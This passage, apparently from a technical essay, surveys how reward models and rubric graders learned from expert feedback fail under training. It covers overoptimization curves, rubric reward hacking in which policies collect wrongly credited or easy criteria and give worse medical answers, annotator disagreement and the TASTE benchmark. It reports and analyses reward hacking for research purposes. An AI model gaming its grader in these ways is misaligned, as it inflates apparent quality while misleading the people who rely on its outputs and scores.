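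The bound requires strong log-concavity, and $c$ measures how strongly that condition holds. Roughly, if valuing chocolate more leads someone to choose it over vanilla, valuing it even more must never make them switch back. Hong and colleagues show that this condition can fail even in a simple navigation task.

The bound can also be too loose to be much comfort. For a person who misjudges where actions lead, the divergence on the right is at most

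$$\frac{2\,|A|\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

times the size of the misjudgement, where $|A|$ is the number of actions and $R_{\max}$ the largest reward. With four actions, rewards of at most 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, the multiplier is 80,000.

The experiments are more encouraging. Hong and colleagues simulated people who were short-sighted, overconfident about their control or still learning the task, in small grid worlds or a spacecraft-landing game. They then recorded ten real players of the landing game, who tended to underestimate gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. As the assumed model of the players came closer to their real behaviour, the error in the inferred reward fell, and small errors in the model never caused large errors in the reward.

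These tests were favorable to the method. The unknown reward was a single number, such as the position of the landing pad. To model the players better, Hong and colleagues mixed in a policy trained on the players' moves in games where the experimenters knew the goal. A developer who wants to learn what makes a research question promising has no recordings of people pursuing that goal in which the true reward is known.

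Skalse and Abate object to the way Hong and colleagues measure error, because rewards of 0.001 and −0.001 for the same action are numerically close but lead to opposite behaviour. Using their own measure, Skalse and Abate found that the optimality model of the demonstrator tolerates no errors. The Boltzmann-rational model still identifies the best policies as long as the person takes the best action more often than any other. To rank all policies correctly, however, it can be wrong only about $\beta$, the person's reliability.

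Errors about the person's patience or understanding of the world are worse. Skalse and Abate proved in 2024 that, however small such an error is, in some cases the inferred reward is at least about half the maximum distance from the true one, which makes the two nearly unrelated. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023), they had presumed that a slightly wrong discount factor would lead to a similar reward.

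They proved something similar for small errors in the observed policy, though the proof uses people who are almost indifferent between all their options. Few demonstrators are that indifferent, and experts commenting on work in their own field surely aren't.

The two groups disagree less than it appears. Skalse and Abate consider every possible reward, so any small error badly distorts at least one of them. Hong and colleagues assume that a single reward fits the data best and search among a few candidates of known form, which excludes most of the rewards that a small error would badly distort. Skalse and Abate note in their 2023 paper that a wrong discount factor does no harm if the reward can be nonzero for only one kind of step.

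The danger therefore grows with the range of rewards the grader can represent. A reward built from five hand-written features is probably safe if the model of the reviewers is roughly correct. A large neural network that can assign any score to any text is closer to the case Skalse and Abate describe, and would need some other restriction, such as a strong preference for rewards that experts can recognise as reasonable.

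Better models of people would also reduce the error. Researchers have tried to learn people's biases from data, but Hong and colleagues report that an attempt to do so across similar tasks was difficult without prior knowledge of the biases.

### The assumption that curation adds

Under the theorem, inferring the reward requires an assumption about the planner, the reward or both. The assumption could be that people mostly act in their own interest, that they usually tell the truth about their reasons, or that addiction doesn't count as a preference. Steinhardt and Evans mention another proposal, that people's choices reflect their values better when they have taken time to think, consulted experts or tried out the options. The foundation could apply this by preferring comments that reviewers had a week to revise.

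Curation adds an assumption of this kind. An editor who declares a comment good is claiming that the planner worked this time and that the reviewer did something worth wanting. This rules out the possibility that the reviewer is a saboteur who keeps failing, because in that case the selected comments would be the worst ones by the true reward. If the editor also says that the selected comments are better than the rest, the reward can't be zero everywhere.

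A curated archive cannot rule out a reward of 1 for whatever the chosen reviewers do and 0 for anything else, because that reward fits the archive perfectly. A critic trained to recognise expert work learns something close to this, so it also rewards the experts' favourite phrases.

An editor can correct the experts' reviews to rule out a reward for doing what the reviewer did. Suppose the editor deletes a question about sample size from a historian's review and marks the new version as better. That reward is now wrong because it scores the original higher. Corrections like this show where a reviewer's behaviour differs from the goal, which unedited examples can't show however carefully someone selects them.

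The editor's decisions are behaviour too, so in theory they could come from an anti-rational editor, who wants bad reviews but picks good ones. In practice the foundation believes its editor when they say the chosen reviews are good, and for most purposes it should. But the assumption that the examples are good is weaker when nobody has judged them individually, as when a foundation picks reviewers by reputation or a developer picks papers by citations.

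## What happens when a system is trained hard against a learned grader

A grader can be right about almost every comment and still be a bad target for training. Suppose the foundation's assistant writes 1,000 comments, 10 of them excellent. The grader gives top marks to those 10 and, by mistake, to 20 others. It grades 98% of the comments correctly, but two-thirds of the comments with top marks don't deserve them. Training makes the assistant write more comments like those 30, so it learns mostly from the grader's mistakes.

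This selection happens even if the grader never gets less accurate. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, describe a simple case in which the grader's score $\hat{x}$ is the true quality $x$ plus independent noise $z$. If both are normally distributed around zero, the expected quality of an output with score $\hat{x}$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[x \mid \hat{x}] = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(x)}{\mathrm{Var}(x)+\mathrm{Var}(z)}\;\hat{x}$$

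With equal variances, the assistant improves only half as much as its score rises, but harder training never makes it worse.

True quality can fall once training leads the policy to produce outputs unlike the ones the grader learned from. For example, reviewers rarely write more than a page or two, and within that range longer comments may well be better, so a grader could learn to reward length. If the assistant then writes six pages, the grader keeps raising the score because it was not trained on comments that long, even though the later pages don't help the author.

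### The 2022 curve

Gao and colleagues measured how the true reward rises and falls as training continues. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a large reward model in place of human labelers. They had this "gold" grader choose the better output in each of 100,000 pairs, trained smaller graders on its choices, and treated its score as the true reward.

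The simplest way to optimise against a grader is best-of-$n$ selection, in which the policy writes $n$ outputs and the grader picks one. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-$n$, the divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$. Gao and colleagues found that the true reward, counted from the starting policy's average, follows

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\,d)$$

where $a$ is the initial rate of improvement and $b$ sets how quickly the grader's errors catch up. With $a = 1$ and $b = 0.25$, the true reward peaks at $d = 2$ and is back to zero at $d = 4$. In best-of-$n$ terms, the peak comes when the grader chooses among about 150 drafts. At around 24 million drafts, its choice is no better than the policy's first attempt. The researchers settled on the formula using values of $n$ up to 1,000, then tested it successfully up to 60,000.

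Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall, with $\log d$ in place of the second $d$. It also moved the policy much further from its starting point for the same gain, so a safe distance for one method doesn't apply to the other. Larger graders and more comparisons reduced the damage. Below about 2,000 comparisons, graders hardly beat chance, and training on the same comparisons four times didn't help.

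In these experiments, the usual penalty for moving away from the starting policy worked like stopping training early. At any given distance from the starting policy, the trained policy reached the same true reward with or without the penalty. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

These were GPT-3 models, and the curve now matters mainly as the first of several. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning version of the curve also fits methods that train no separate reward model, a family that includes DITTO. A developer therefore can't avoid over-optimisation by leaving out the grader.

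Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the curve depends on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. If people's comparisons cover $M$ pairs of outputs and the policy may move a KL divergence of at most $K$ from its start, the gain in true reward is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\,\min\{K,\; \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the spread of true quality among outputs and $p$ is the fraction of outputs relevant to a given prompt. The bound suggests letting the budget $K$ grow with $\log(pM)$. A smaller budget leaves some of the information in the comparisons unused, and a larger one risks over-optimisation.

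The best achievable gain is predicted to grow with the square root of the logarithm of $M$, the number of comparisons. Ignoring constants, doubling the gain achievable with 1,000 comparisons would take about a trillion. In experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, this formula explained 99.2% of the variation in peak reward for the smallest grader, while growth in proportion to $M$ explained only 57.1%. A plain logarithm explained 99.0%, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the square root.

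The foundation has two gaps, one between a learned grader and its labels and one between the labels and what people want. Both studies measure only the first, because they define the gold grader as correct.

### Fresh expert feedback

Aouad and colleagues' bound assumes that the developer collects all the comparisons in advance. The developer can instead pause training, ask experts about the policy's current outputs, and update the grader. Unlike the critics in RARO and VARL, an expert who reads these outputs can object to a fault that no demonstration would have revealed.

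Gao and colleagues calculate from their reinforcement learning curve that splitting a run into $k$ rounds, with a fresh grader in each, would add $b\,d\log k$ to the true reward. Going from one round to two would help as much as going from 10 to 20. The calculation assumes that $a$ and $b$ stay the same in every round, which they didn't test. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, also describes diminishing gains from repeated retraining.

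Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, tested fresh feedback on two tasks without an answer key. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, wrote 1,000-word short stories on a given topic, and Claude Haiku 4.5 read a proposal for AI alignment research and planned the best first experiment that would take about a week. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.1 for stories and Claude Opus 4.5 for plans, stood in for the human expert and gave each output a long critique and a score out of 100. The everyday grader was a copy of the weak model used as the policy. Using an expert more capable than the grader in this way is a form of sandwiching.

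To find out what was achievable, they first trained each policy directly on the expert's scores, using on the order of 100,000 expert judgements. Stories improved by 39 points and plans by 18. Even this had a limit, because the outputs eventually became too much alike and the researchers cut training off by hand. They then expressed every cheaper method as a share of that improvement:

$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{score reached} - \text{starting score}}{\text{best score} - \text{starting score}}$$

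| Source of the reward | Short stories | Experiment plans |
|---|---|---|
| Weak grader with the expert's instructions | 8% | 39% |
| Weak grader with rubrics in its prompt | Up to 35%, with 50 times fewer expert judgements | About 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Grader fine-tuned on full written feedback | About 80% with up to 20 times fewer, or 100% with 3 times fewer | 100% with 10 times fewer |

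The weak grader's figures make it look better than it is, because they come from the best point in the run, just before the expert's scores began to fall. A developer without an expert wouldn't know where that point was.

For the prompted rubrics, Ye and Benton trained the policy against the grader and at intervals had the expert score about 100 outputs. Each time the expert's scores fell, they paused training, collected critiques of the policy's latest outputs, had the expert model write new rubrics from those critiques, and resumed. The first set of rubrics helped with stories. Later sets barely helped, apparently because a grader becomes harder to correct through its instructions once the policy has optimised against it. On plans, the rubrics did no better than the expert's original instructions.

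Fine-tuning changed the grader more deeply, training it to reproduce the expert's whole critique, with a new batch of critiques every few hundred steps. Ye and Benton also used each of the graders from successive rounds to train a new policy from scratch. On stories, the second- and third-round graders recovered the full gap, but the first-round grader, which was trained only on critiques of the original model's outputs, did not. This is the best evidence in the study that feedback has to cover what the policy writes later in training.

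When a grader learned only the expert's scores, the policy over-optimised against it within 200 steps of every update, even though the grader had as many expert judgements as the most heavily trained of the others. Written feedback worked as well without scores as with them. Words surely carry more information than numbers, but the scores-only grader also graded without writing a critique first, so some of its weakness may come from the lack of reasoning.

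Agreement between grader and expert turned out to be an unreliable warning. Let $A(y)$ be how far the grader's score for an output exceeds its average for that prompt. For a small training step of size $\eta$, the expert's average score should change by about

$$\Delta J \approx \eta\;\mathbb{E}\big[R_{\text{expert}}(y)\,A(y)\big]$$

so any positive correlation between the two should produce improvement. In practice, the researchers' estimates of this kind mostly predicted improvement even while the expert's scores were falling. They suggest that some failures, such as incoherent or overlong stories, arrive too suddenly for the approximation. The foundation would therefore have to keep checking outputs during training, however well its grader agreed with reviewers beforehand.

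The study did not test the method with human experts or readers, and nobody ran the planned experiments. Recovering the full gap means that Opus scored the results as highly as if it had graded everything itself, not that readers would enjoy the stories. Opus can also explain thousands of scores consistently in the same format, whereas human experts' stated criteria may not match the scores they give. In the planning task, the grader and the expert came from the same company, which may have made the expert's judgement easier to learn. The reductions in expert feedback are also measured against a very large baseline. Even the fine-tuning run on stories that used the least feedback began with 3,000 critiques, which would take a human expert 1,500 hours at half an hour each.

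### Turning judgement into criteria

If an expert's time is scarce, it makes sense to write the standard down once, as a rubric, and let a model apply it. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces rubrics to educational assessment and describes how developers used them first to evaluate and then to train language models.

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, give the standard formula. A grader checks each criterion $j$ and reports $c_j = 1$ if the output meets it and 0 if not. The reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

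$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

They set the weight at 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall. With these weights, the foundation might score two comments on a proposal whose design has a fatal flaw:

| Criterion | Weight | Comment A | Comment B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the fatal flaw | 1.0 | No | Yes |
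| Asks about sample size | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| Points to relevant earlier work | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| Suggests a timetable | 0.3 | Yes | No |
| Mentions a strength of the proposal | 0.3 | Yes | No |
| Makes no false claims | 0.9 | Yes | Yes |
| **Reward** | | **0.74** | **0.49** |

The author needs comment B, but comment A gets the higher reward.

Rubrics nevertheless did well in Gunjal and colleagues' experiments. For each medical or scientific question, a language model read a reference answer and wrote between seven and 20 criteria. Compared with training on a grader's plain score from 1 to 10, training on these criteria raised scores by up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with physician-written rubrics, and by up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. Training worked best when the grader saw all the criteria and gave one overall score, rather than when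 scores for each criterion were combined in a weighted sum.

A smaller experiment compared ways of learning from demonstrations, using prompts from HealthBench itself. A model fine-tuned on expert answers scored 20.4%. Turning reference answers into rubrics and training on those raised the score to 35.9%, slightly more than the 34.8% from rubrics written by humans. When the model wrote rubrics without seeing the reference answers, the score was 32.0%. The reference answers evidently contained useful information that the model would not have included in rubrics on its own, and training on rubrics made better use of it than imitation did.

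The HealthBench gains are weaker evidence of improvement than they appear, because GPT-4o-mini graded both the training and the main evaluation, and both used rubrics. A policy that had learned to write answers GPT-4o-mini scores highly, whether or not they were better, would also have done well. The gain on the science test, which doesn't have this weakness, was much smaller.

### Credit for criteria that an answer doesn't meet

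Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, checked a training grader's verdicts against a panel of three stronger models from different companies. Every 25 training steps, they counted how many of the criteria for which a policy had newly received credit were ones that all three models rejected.

With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the share of wrong credits rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. The training reward kept rising while the panel's reward levelled off. On HealthBench, the medical policy peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. Larger policies followed the same pattern.

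Before training, GPT-4o-mini wrongly gave credit in only about 10% of its medicine verdicts. That figure is a share of all verdicts, while the later figures are shares of new credits only, so they aren't directly comparable. The contrast is still what would result if training selected for answers the grader wrongly credits, making its rare mistakes common.

Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrongly awarded credits into three types of error. In 36% of cases, the grader accepted an answer that met only some parts of a criterion. For example, a comment might get credit for "explains why the sample is too small and proposes a remedy" without proposing one. In 35%, the grader credited the answer with something it hadn't stated, perhaps inferring an objection from a worried tone. In the remaining 29%, the grader accepted something merely related, such as a general remark about statistics when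 the criterion required a particular test.

These proportions hardly changed during training or between graders. A stronger grader, GPT-OSS-120B, made about a seventh as many of these errors, and its share of wrong credits stayed between 15% and 28% without rising. The policy produced more and more of the answers that graders already tended to misread and apparently found no new exploits, which suggests that developers could look for the likely exploits before training.

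### Criteria that nobody wrote

Better grading left a different problem, which Mahmoud and colleagues found when they had the panel compare the original model's answers with those of the medical policy trained with the stronger grader. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but the same judges preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't.

On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained about one point for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. The rubrics partly explain this, because 90.2% of their weight went to what an answer should contain and only 8.6% to errors or faults it should avoid. It is fairly easy to list what a good answer includes but impossible to list every way an answer might mislead or ramble.

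Even the judges without rubrics were told to score conciseness and to mark down long answers with several errors, which primed them to penalize the trained model's faults. Those may be the faults a patient should worry about, but the 78.4% figure partly reflects the instructions. All the judges were models, and each configuration was trained only once.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found a similar reversal in medicine and traced much of it to the weighted sum. Training raised a policy's coverage of detailed medical criteria from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on physicians' separate criteria for getting the main decision right for the user fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When told only that a baby had a fever, the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and met neither of the physicians' criteria for the case, one of which was that the answer not bury the referral in text.

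The incentive was visible before training. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 cases and recorded the change in reward. Naming one more concrete item raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase could change it. Under a weighted sum, a policy gets the same credit for an easy criterion as for a hard one of equal weight, so it learns the easy ones and can score well while missing the decision that matters. Comment A in the foundation's table gets its 0.74 this way.

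Length alone didn't cause the loss, since cutting the answers by 42% didn't change the physicians' score. Grouping the criteria so that they had to be met together, with their wording unchanged, recovered a third of the loss.

None of this happened in creative writing, where two judges without rubrics preferred the trained model almost every time. They also tended to prefer it in general dialogue, but they disagreed completely about science. A story with several good features may be good even if it lacks others, whereas a single omission can make medical advice useless. Comments on research proposals seem closer to the medical case.

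### Remedies and their costs

Wrong credits and missing criteria need different remedies. A stronger grader gives fewer wrong credits, and in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments it also cut the loss of overall quality by more than half in medicine and by about four-fifths in science. But a stronger grader costs substantially more to run, and even a perfectly accurate one would not make up for criteria missing from the rubric.

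Detecting when to stop training takes fewer resources. Mahmoud and colleagues had the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less probable those answers would be without the rubric. This gap should shrink as the policy learns to follow the rubric unprompted. Under the weak grader, the gap stopped shrinking within 100 steps of the point where the panel's reward peaked, so a developer could have stopped there without consulting the panel. With the stronger grader, the gap kept shrinking until the end of the run, even though the judges without rubrics preferred the original model. The gap depends on the rubric, so it did not reveal problems that the rubric left out.

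Another method is to score only a random subset of the criteria at each step, so that the policy can't specialise in one fixed list. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes this and notes that it needs no extra calls to the grader. It also avoids the work of writing negative criteria for known faults. But because the method adds no criteria, it can't test for anything missing from the list.

Grouping criteria addresses the problem with the weighted sum. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a model sorts each checklist into two to five groups, and a group counts only if the answer meets all of its criteria. In a group of three, if the other two criteria are each met half the time, independently, meeting the third earns credit only a quarter of the time, so collecting isolated easy points is no longer worthwhile. Each group also has a failure clause that cancels its credit if, for example, the answer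 delays urgent care. This method raised the physicians' score from 26.0 to 36.8 and coverage to 35.0. The untrained model still had a much higher physicians' score, 54.1, although its cautious answers covered less.

Grouping also removes credit for partial progress. If the foundation groups the fatal flaw with sample size and earlier work, comment A falls from 0.74 to 0.38, but comment B falls to 0.23 because it meets only one of the three criteria. To put B ahead, the foundation would need a failure clause for comments that miss the flaw.

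All-or-nothing rewards can stall training altogether. Many reinforcement learning methods compare several outputs for the same prompt, and learn nothing if all of them get the same reward. Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, give the probability of this for $G$ outputs that each succeed with probability $q$:

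$$q^G + (1-q)^G$$

With eight outputs and a 10% chance of success, 43% of prompts teach the policy nothing, and these are mostly the hard ones.

Their own remedy starts from a small amount of expert judgement. The task was to rewrite a question so that a search system would find the answer. Experts graded about 100 rewrites and explained their verdicts, and the researchers condensed the explanations into four weighted criteria, such as keeping the question's meaning and its key names. They had a model apply the criteria, checked its scores against expert labels, and only then began training. The reward combined the rubric with an objective measure of the search results:

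$$R = a\,R_{\text{search}} + (1-a)\,R_{\text{rubric}}$$

The trained system put a passage containing the answer among the top three results for 74.0% of questions. Leaving the question unchanged gave 71.9%, so the system gained about two points over that baseline, while training on a yes-or-no reward gave only 68.0%. A graded search measure without the rubric also gave 71.9%, which suggests that the gain came from the experts' criteria. The result hardly depended on the weight $a$, and two judges that had no rubric and were not used in training also rated the final answers slightly higher.

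The foundation could copy most of this procedure, but not the objective half of the reward, which relied on questions with known answers. Without that half, nothing would offset a mistake in the rubric. Bansal and colleagues warn that a small group of experts can pass its blind spots on to everything the system does, and they advise rechecking the rubric whenever the experts, the documents or the field change.

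Other methods revise the rubric itself. *RubricArmor* (2026) looks for defects and repairs them before training starts, which is convenient, but the repairs can't draw on anything the policy does later. *MetaRubric* (2026) rewrites and reweights criteria during training in response to the policy's errors, while keeping to what the original rubric was meant to require. Somebody still has to notice any requirement that the rubric's writers never thought of. For the foundation, that means asking reviewers to read the assistant's latest comments every few hundred training steps and say what has gone wrong, including faults that no human reviewer ever had.

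## When experts disagree about what is good

Reviewers will sometimes make opposite corrections to the assistant's comments. One reviewer deletes the opening praise as padding, and another puts it back because the applicant is a beginner. How the foundation should handle this depends on why they disagree.

The two reviewers may disagree because one misread the draft, or because they understood the task differently, for example if one thought the comment was for the author and the other thought it was for the funding committee. They may also have different tastes in writing, or disagree about values, such as whether the foundation owes beginners encouragement or only candour. Adding reviewers averages out misreadings, and a clearer instruction settles what the task is, but neither removes differences in taste or values.

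### Why annotators disagree

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines how common each kind is in two collections of comparisons that developers use to train chatbots. MultiPref has 10,000 pairs of replies, each judged by four annotators, and HelpSteer2 has 12,000, each judged by three to five. Annotators disagreed about which reply was better in 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs, leaving out cases where everyone had at most a slight preference.

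The researchers read samples of these disagreements and assigned causes, often more than one to a pair:

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| The request was open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Whether to refuse | 5% | 4% |
| How to refuse | 20% | 0% |
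| Limits of the model's abilities | 4% | 4% |
| Errors in a reply | 14% | 24% |

Annotators compared two replies to a user who told the chatbot to pretend to be a database server. In one, the chatbot described itself as a reliable server, and in the other it displayed a command prompt and waited for input. Both are sensible readings of the request. Another user asked whether gold or silver makes a better gift, and the annotators had to choose between a 356-word reply and a 53-word one. The annotators disagreed over values when a user asked about acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet, since one reply rejected the idea and the other listed some methods.

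Zhang and colleagues conclude that individual preferences or unclear requests influenced more than 75% of the disagreements. The shares are rough, because three of the researchers agreed only moderately when they labelled the same examples (about 0.59 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Some apparent differences in taste may also arise because only one annotator noticed an error. For example, someone who prefers the shorter reply may like brevity or may have spotted a mistake in the longer one.

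### What a single reward hides

Suppose 60% of the foundation's reviewers always prefer comment A, which is blunt, and 40% always prefer comment B, which is gentle. A Bradley–Terry grader describes this situation with one number, the gap $\Delta = r_A - r_B$. Training on the reviewers' picks minimises

$$-0.6\log\sigma(\Delta) - 0.4\log\big(1-\sigma(\Delta)\big)$$

where $\sigma(\Delta)$ is the predicted chance that a reviewer picks A. The minimum is at $\sigma(\Delta) = 0.6$, so

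$$\Delta = \log\frac{0.6}{0.4} \approx 0.405$$

Now suppose that all the reviewers lean mildly towards A, and each picks it 60% of the time. The grader learns the same gap of 0.405, because 60% of the picks still go to A. Adding more reviewers wouldn't help distinguish this group from one divided into two firm camps, but asking each reviewer twice would. A reviewer's two answers would always match in the divided group, but only 52% of the time in the mild one ($0.6^2 + 0.4^2$), provided that the reviewers don't remember their first answer.

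Reinforcement learning then turns the modest gap into a near-certainty. With a KL penalty of weight $\beta$ and a policy that starts out writing A and B equally often, the best policy satisfies

$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = e^{\Delta/\beta} = \left(\frac{0.6}{0.4}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

At $\beta = 0.1$ the ratio of blunt to gentle comments is $1.5^{10}$, or about 58 to 1, so the assistant writes the blunt comment about 98% of the time. If 60% of the comments in the archive were blunt and 40% gentle, imitation through supervised fine-tuning would aim for the same proportions. Reinforcement learning would also keep them at $\beta = 1$, but developers usually choose $\beta$ to limit over-optimisation and may not realise that it also determines how often the output follows the majority's preference.

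The 40% who picked B will almost never get the comment they want, unless they picked it by mistake. But imitation would satisfy fewer readers overall. If an assistant can't tell the readers apart, a random 60/40 mixture gives 52% of them the comment they prefer, while writing A 98% of the time satisfies almost 60%. Asking readers which kind they want could satisfy nearly all of them, but a developer who sees only a gap of 0.405 has no reason to consider asking.

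Zhang and colleagues tested whether real graders are less decisive when people are divided. One of their graders, trained on HelpSteer2's combined scores, predicted how helpful each reply in a pair was on a five-point scale. The two scores differed by an average of 1.57 points when annotators agreed on which reply was better, and by 0.86 when most of them called it a tie. When annotators had strong preferences on both sides, the average difference was 1.34, closer to the figure for agreement than to the figure for ties. Other graders behaved similarly, including some trained on each annotator's label separately.

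Combining the labels by majority vote makes this worse, because a two-to-one split goes into training as if it were unanimous. The Bradley–Terry formula can represent an even split as a score gap of zero, so it alone doesn't explain why graders are so decisive. They may have learned that some feature, such as length, usually predicts the preferred answer, and relied on it where opinion was divided.

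One remedy is a grader that predicts a range of scores for each reply instead of a single one. A wide range indicates that people are likely to disagree. Zhang and colleagues' version was better at telling divided cases from agreed ones, improving AUROC by 0.16 (guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1). They also found that language models used as judges consistently pick a winner even when humans are divided. This penalises a chatbot designed to ask for clarification whenever a request is ambiguous.

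### The voting rule inside the reward

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) that when standard preference learning has no information about how the people it learns from differ, it implicitly combines their preferences by the Borda count. Under this voting rule, each voter ranks the options, and an option gets a point for every other option ranked below it. With three or more options, the grader can therefore score one option above another that a majority prefers.

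Suppose 60% of reviewers rank comment A above B and B above C, and the other 40% rank B above C and C above A. If a comment gets two points for each first place and one for each second place, the averages per reviewer are 1.2 for A, 1.4 for B and 0.4 for C. B wins even though 60% of reviewers rank A first. A Bradley–Terry grader trained on equal numbers of all three pairwise comparisons would score B about 0.3 above A. With $\beta = 0.1$, a policy that initially wrote each comment equally often would end up writing B about 95% of the time.

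If the developer leaves C out of the comparisons, A goes back to 98%. No reviewer ranks C first, but including it changes which comment the assistant writes. Choosing which outputs to compare can decide the result, just as choosing who is on a ballot can, though developers rarely think of it that way.

B has a good case, since no reviewer ranks it last. But reviewers can manipulate the Borda count. If A's supporters falsely ranked B last, B would fall to 0.8 points and A would win with 1.2. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that annotators therefore have an incentive to misreport their preferences. Paid annotators with no stake in the result probably won't do this, but reviewers who care which kind of research the foundation funds might.

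### TASTE

Developers can also try to avoid the problem by keeping only cases where experts are likely to agree. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), from a project run by the AI company Anthropic, did this for AI safety research. Its benchmark tests whether a model can tell which of two research proposals an experienced researcher preferred.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote three proposals for each of 45 research questions. Most of the questions came from asking the same model what might have motivated existing human proposals. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals, with four researchers assigned to each question. They gave each proposal an overall score from 1, for typical language-model output, to 5, for the level of an experienced full-time researcher. They also rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong. They had 90 minutes for every 15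 proposals, or six minutes each. Afterwards they discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

Baig and colleagues then measured how often a researcher's preference between two proposals matched that of researchers in the other discussion pair:

| Preferences kept | Agreement with the other pair |
|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% |
| Strong confidence, before discussion | 59% |
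| All, after discussion | 49% |
| Strong confidence, after discussion | 68% |
| Strong confidence, after discussion, scores at least two points apart | 83% |

Discussion didn't raise agreement overall, and confidence before discussion raised it only a little. Combining the two raised it more, perhaps because researchers can better judge how sure to be after a colleague has challenged them. Discussion also seems to do more than cancel out random errors, because averaging the two partners' original scores gave only 57%.

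These figures come from small samples. The 68% is based on 58 preferences and the 83% on 18. One researcher supplied 30 of the 58, and that researcher's agreement rose only from 59% to 62%. Agreement rose for all seven researchers who had any strong-confidence preferences after discussion, but six of them contributed eight or fewer each.

To get more pairs, Baig and colleagues also compared proposals written for different questions. They kept a pair if one researcher was strongly confident about both proposals after discussion and had scored them at least two points apart. This gave 166 pairs, but one proposal appeared in 40 of them. Limiting each proposal to ten appearances left 92 pairs.

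Other researchers' scores agreed with the labels on 77% of these pairs, excluding ties. Often no researcher outside the original discussion had read both proposals, so the estimate combines different people's scores for the two. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%. One researcher supplied 38 of the 92 labels, so a model's result depends heavily on how well it predicts that person.

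Baig and colleagues tested 19 models, including these:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 60% |
| Kimi K3 | 59% |
| Grok 4.5 | 58% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 51% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41% |
| Human researchers (estimate) | 77% |

With 92 pairs, each figure is uncertain by about ten points. Only Fable 5 scored above chance, by a narrow margin. Its score rose from 48% at its lowest reasoning setting to 60% at its highest. The newest model tested came out in July 2026, and developers have released stronger ones since.

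Some of the models' errors came from misunderstanding the task. Judges were told to ignore how well a proposal answered its question, but models often based their choice on that. Fable 5 judged 69% of pairs from different questions correctly, but only 31% of pairs from the same question. Hiding the question raised five leading models' accuracy on same-question pairs by an average of 17 percentage points, though there were only 18 such pairs.

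Another part of the gap concerns how the models weigh different qualities. Baig and colleagues separately asked the five models which proposal in each pair was more novel. The answers correlated with the researchers' preferences (between 0.36 and 0.51) but hardly at all with the models' own preferences, which followed their judgements of which project was more important. The models could apparently recognise novelty, which the researchers cared about, but gave it little weight. Training on expert judgements might correct this more easily than an inability to recognise novelty.

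Part of the 17-point gap between the researchers and the models may come from discussion, because the researchers had talked the proposals over with a colleague and the models worked alone.

### What agreement leaves out

Baig and colleagues recorded the researchers' discussions and had a language model sort 129 disagreements by main cause. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, in 6% both found the text confusing, and in 9% one didn't know about relevant earlier work. Another 5% concerned how well the proposal answered its question. Filtering out disagreements like these loses little, since most would disappear with more careful reading or better information.

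The largest group of disagreements, at 23%, came from different expectations about facts, such as whether a technique would work in new settings. These questions have answers, and the researcher in the minority may know something that the others don't. In another 21%, the researchers weighed importance, feasibility and novelty differently. The remaining 19% had other causes.

Some dissenting views pass the filters, because the filters depend on one researcher's confidence and scores rather than on a vote. For 16 of the 92 pairs, most comparisons with other researchers' scores go against the label. But the filters do remove pairs with close scores. TASTE contains only pairs at least two points apart, while a foundation that can afford only one of two proposals, scored 4 and 5, must judge a one-point difference. A model could do very well on TASTE and still be no help in choosing among the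 ten best proposals.

A grader trained on such a set would also have no examples of reasonable disagreement to learn from, and Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that it would still score such cases decisively. A developer can reduce this risk by keeping the discarded pairs as a separate test, on which a good grader should give uncertain scores.

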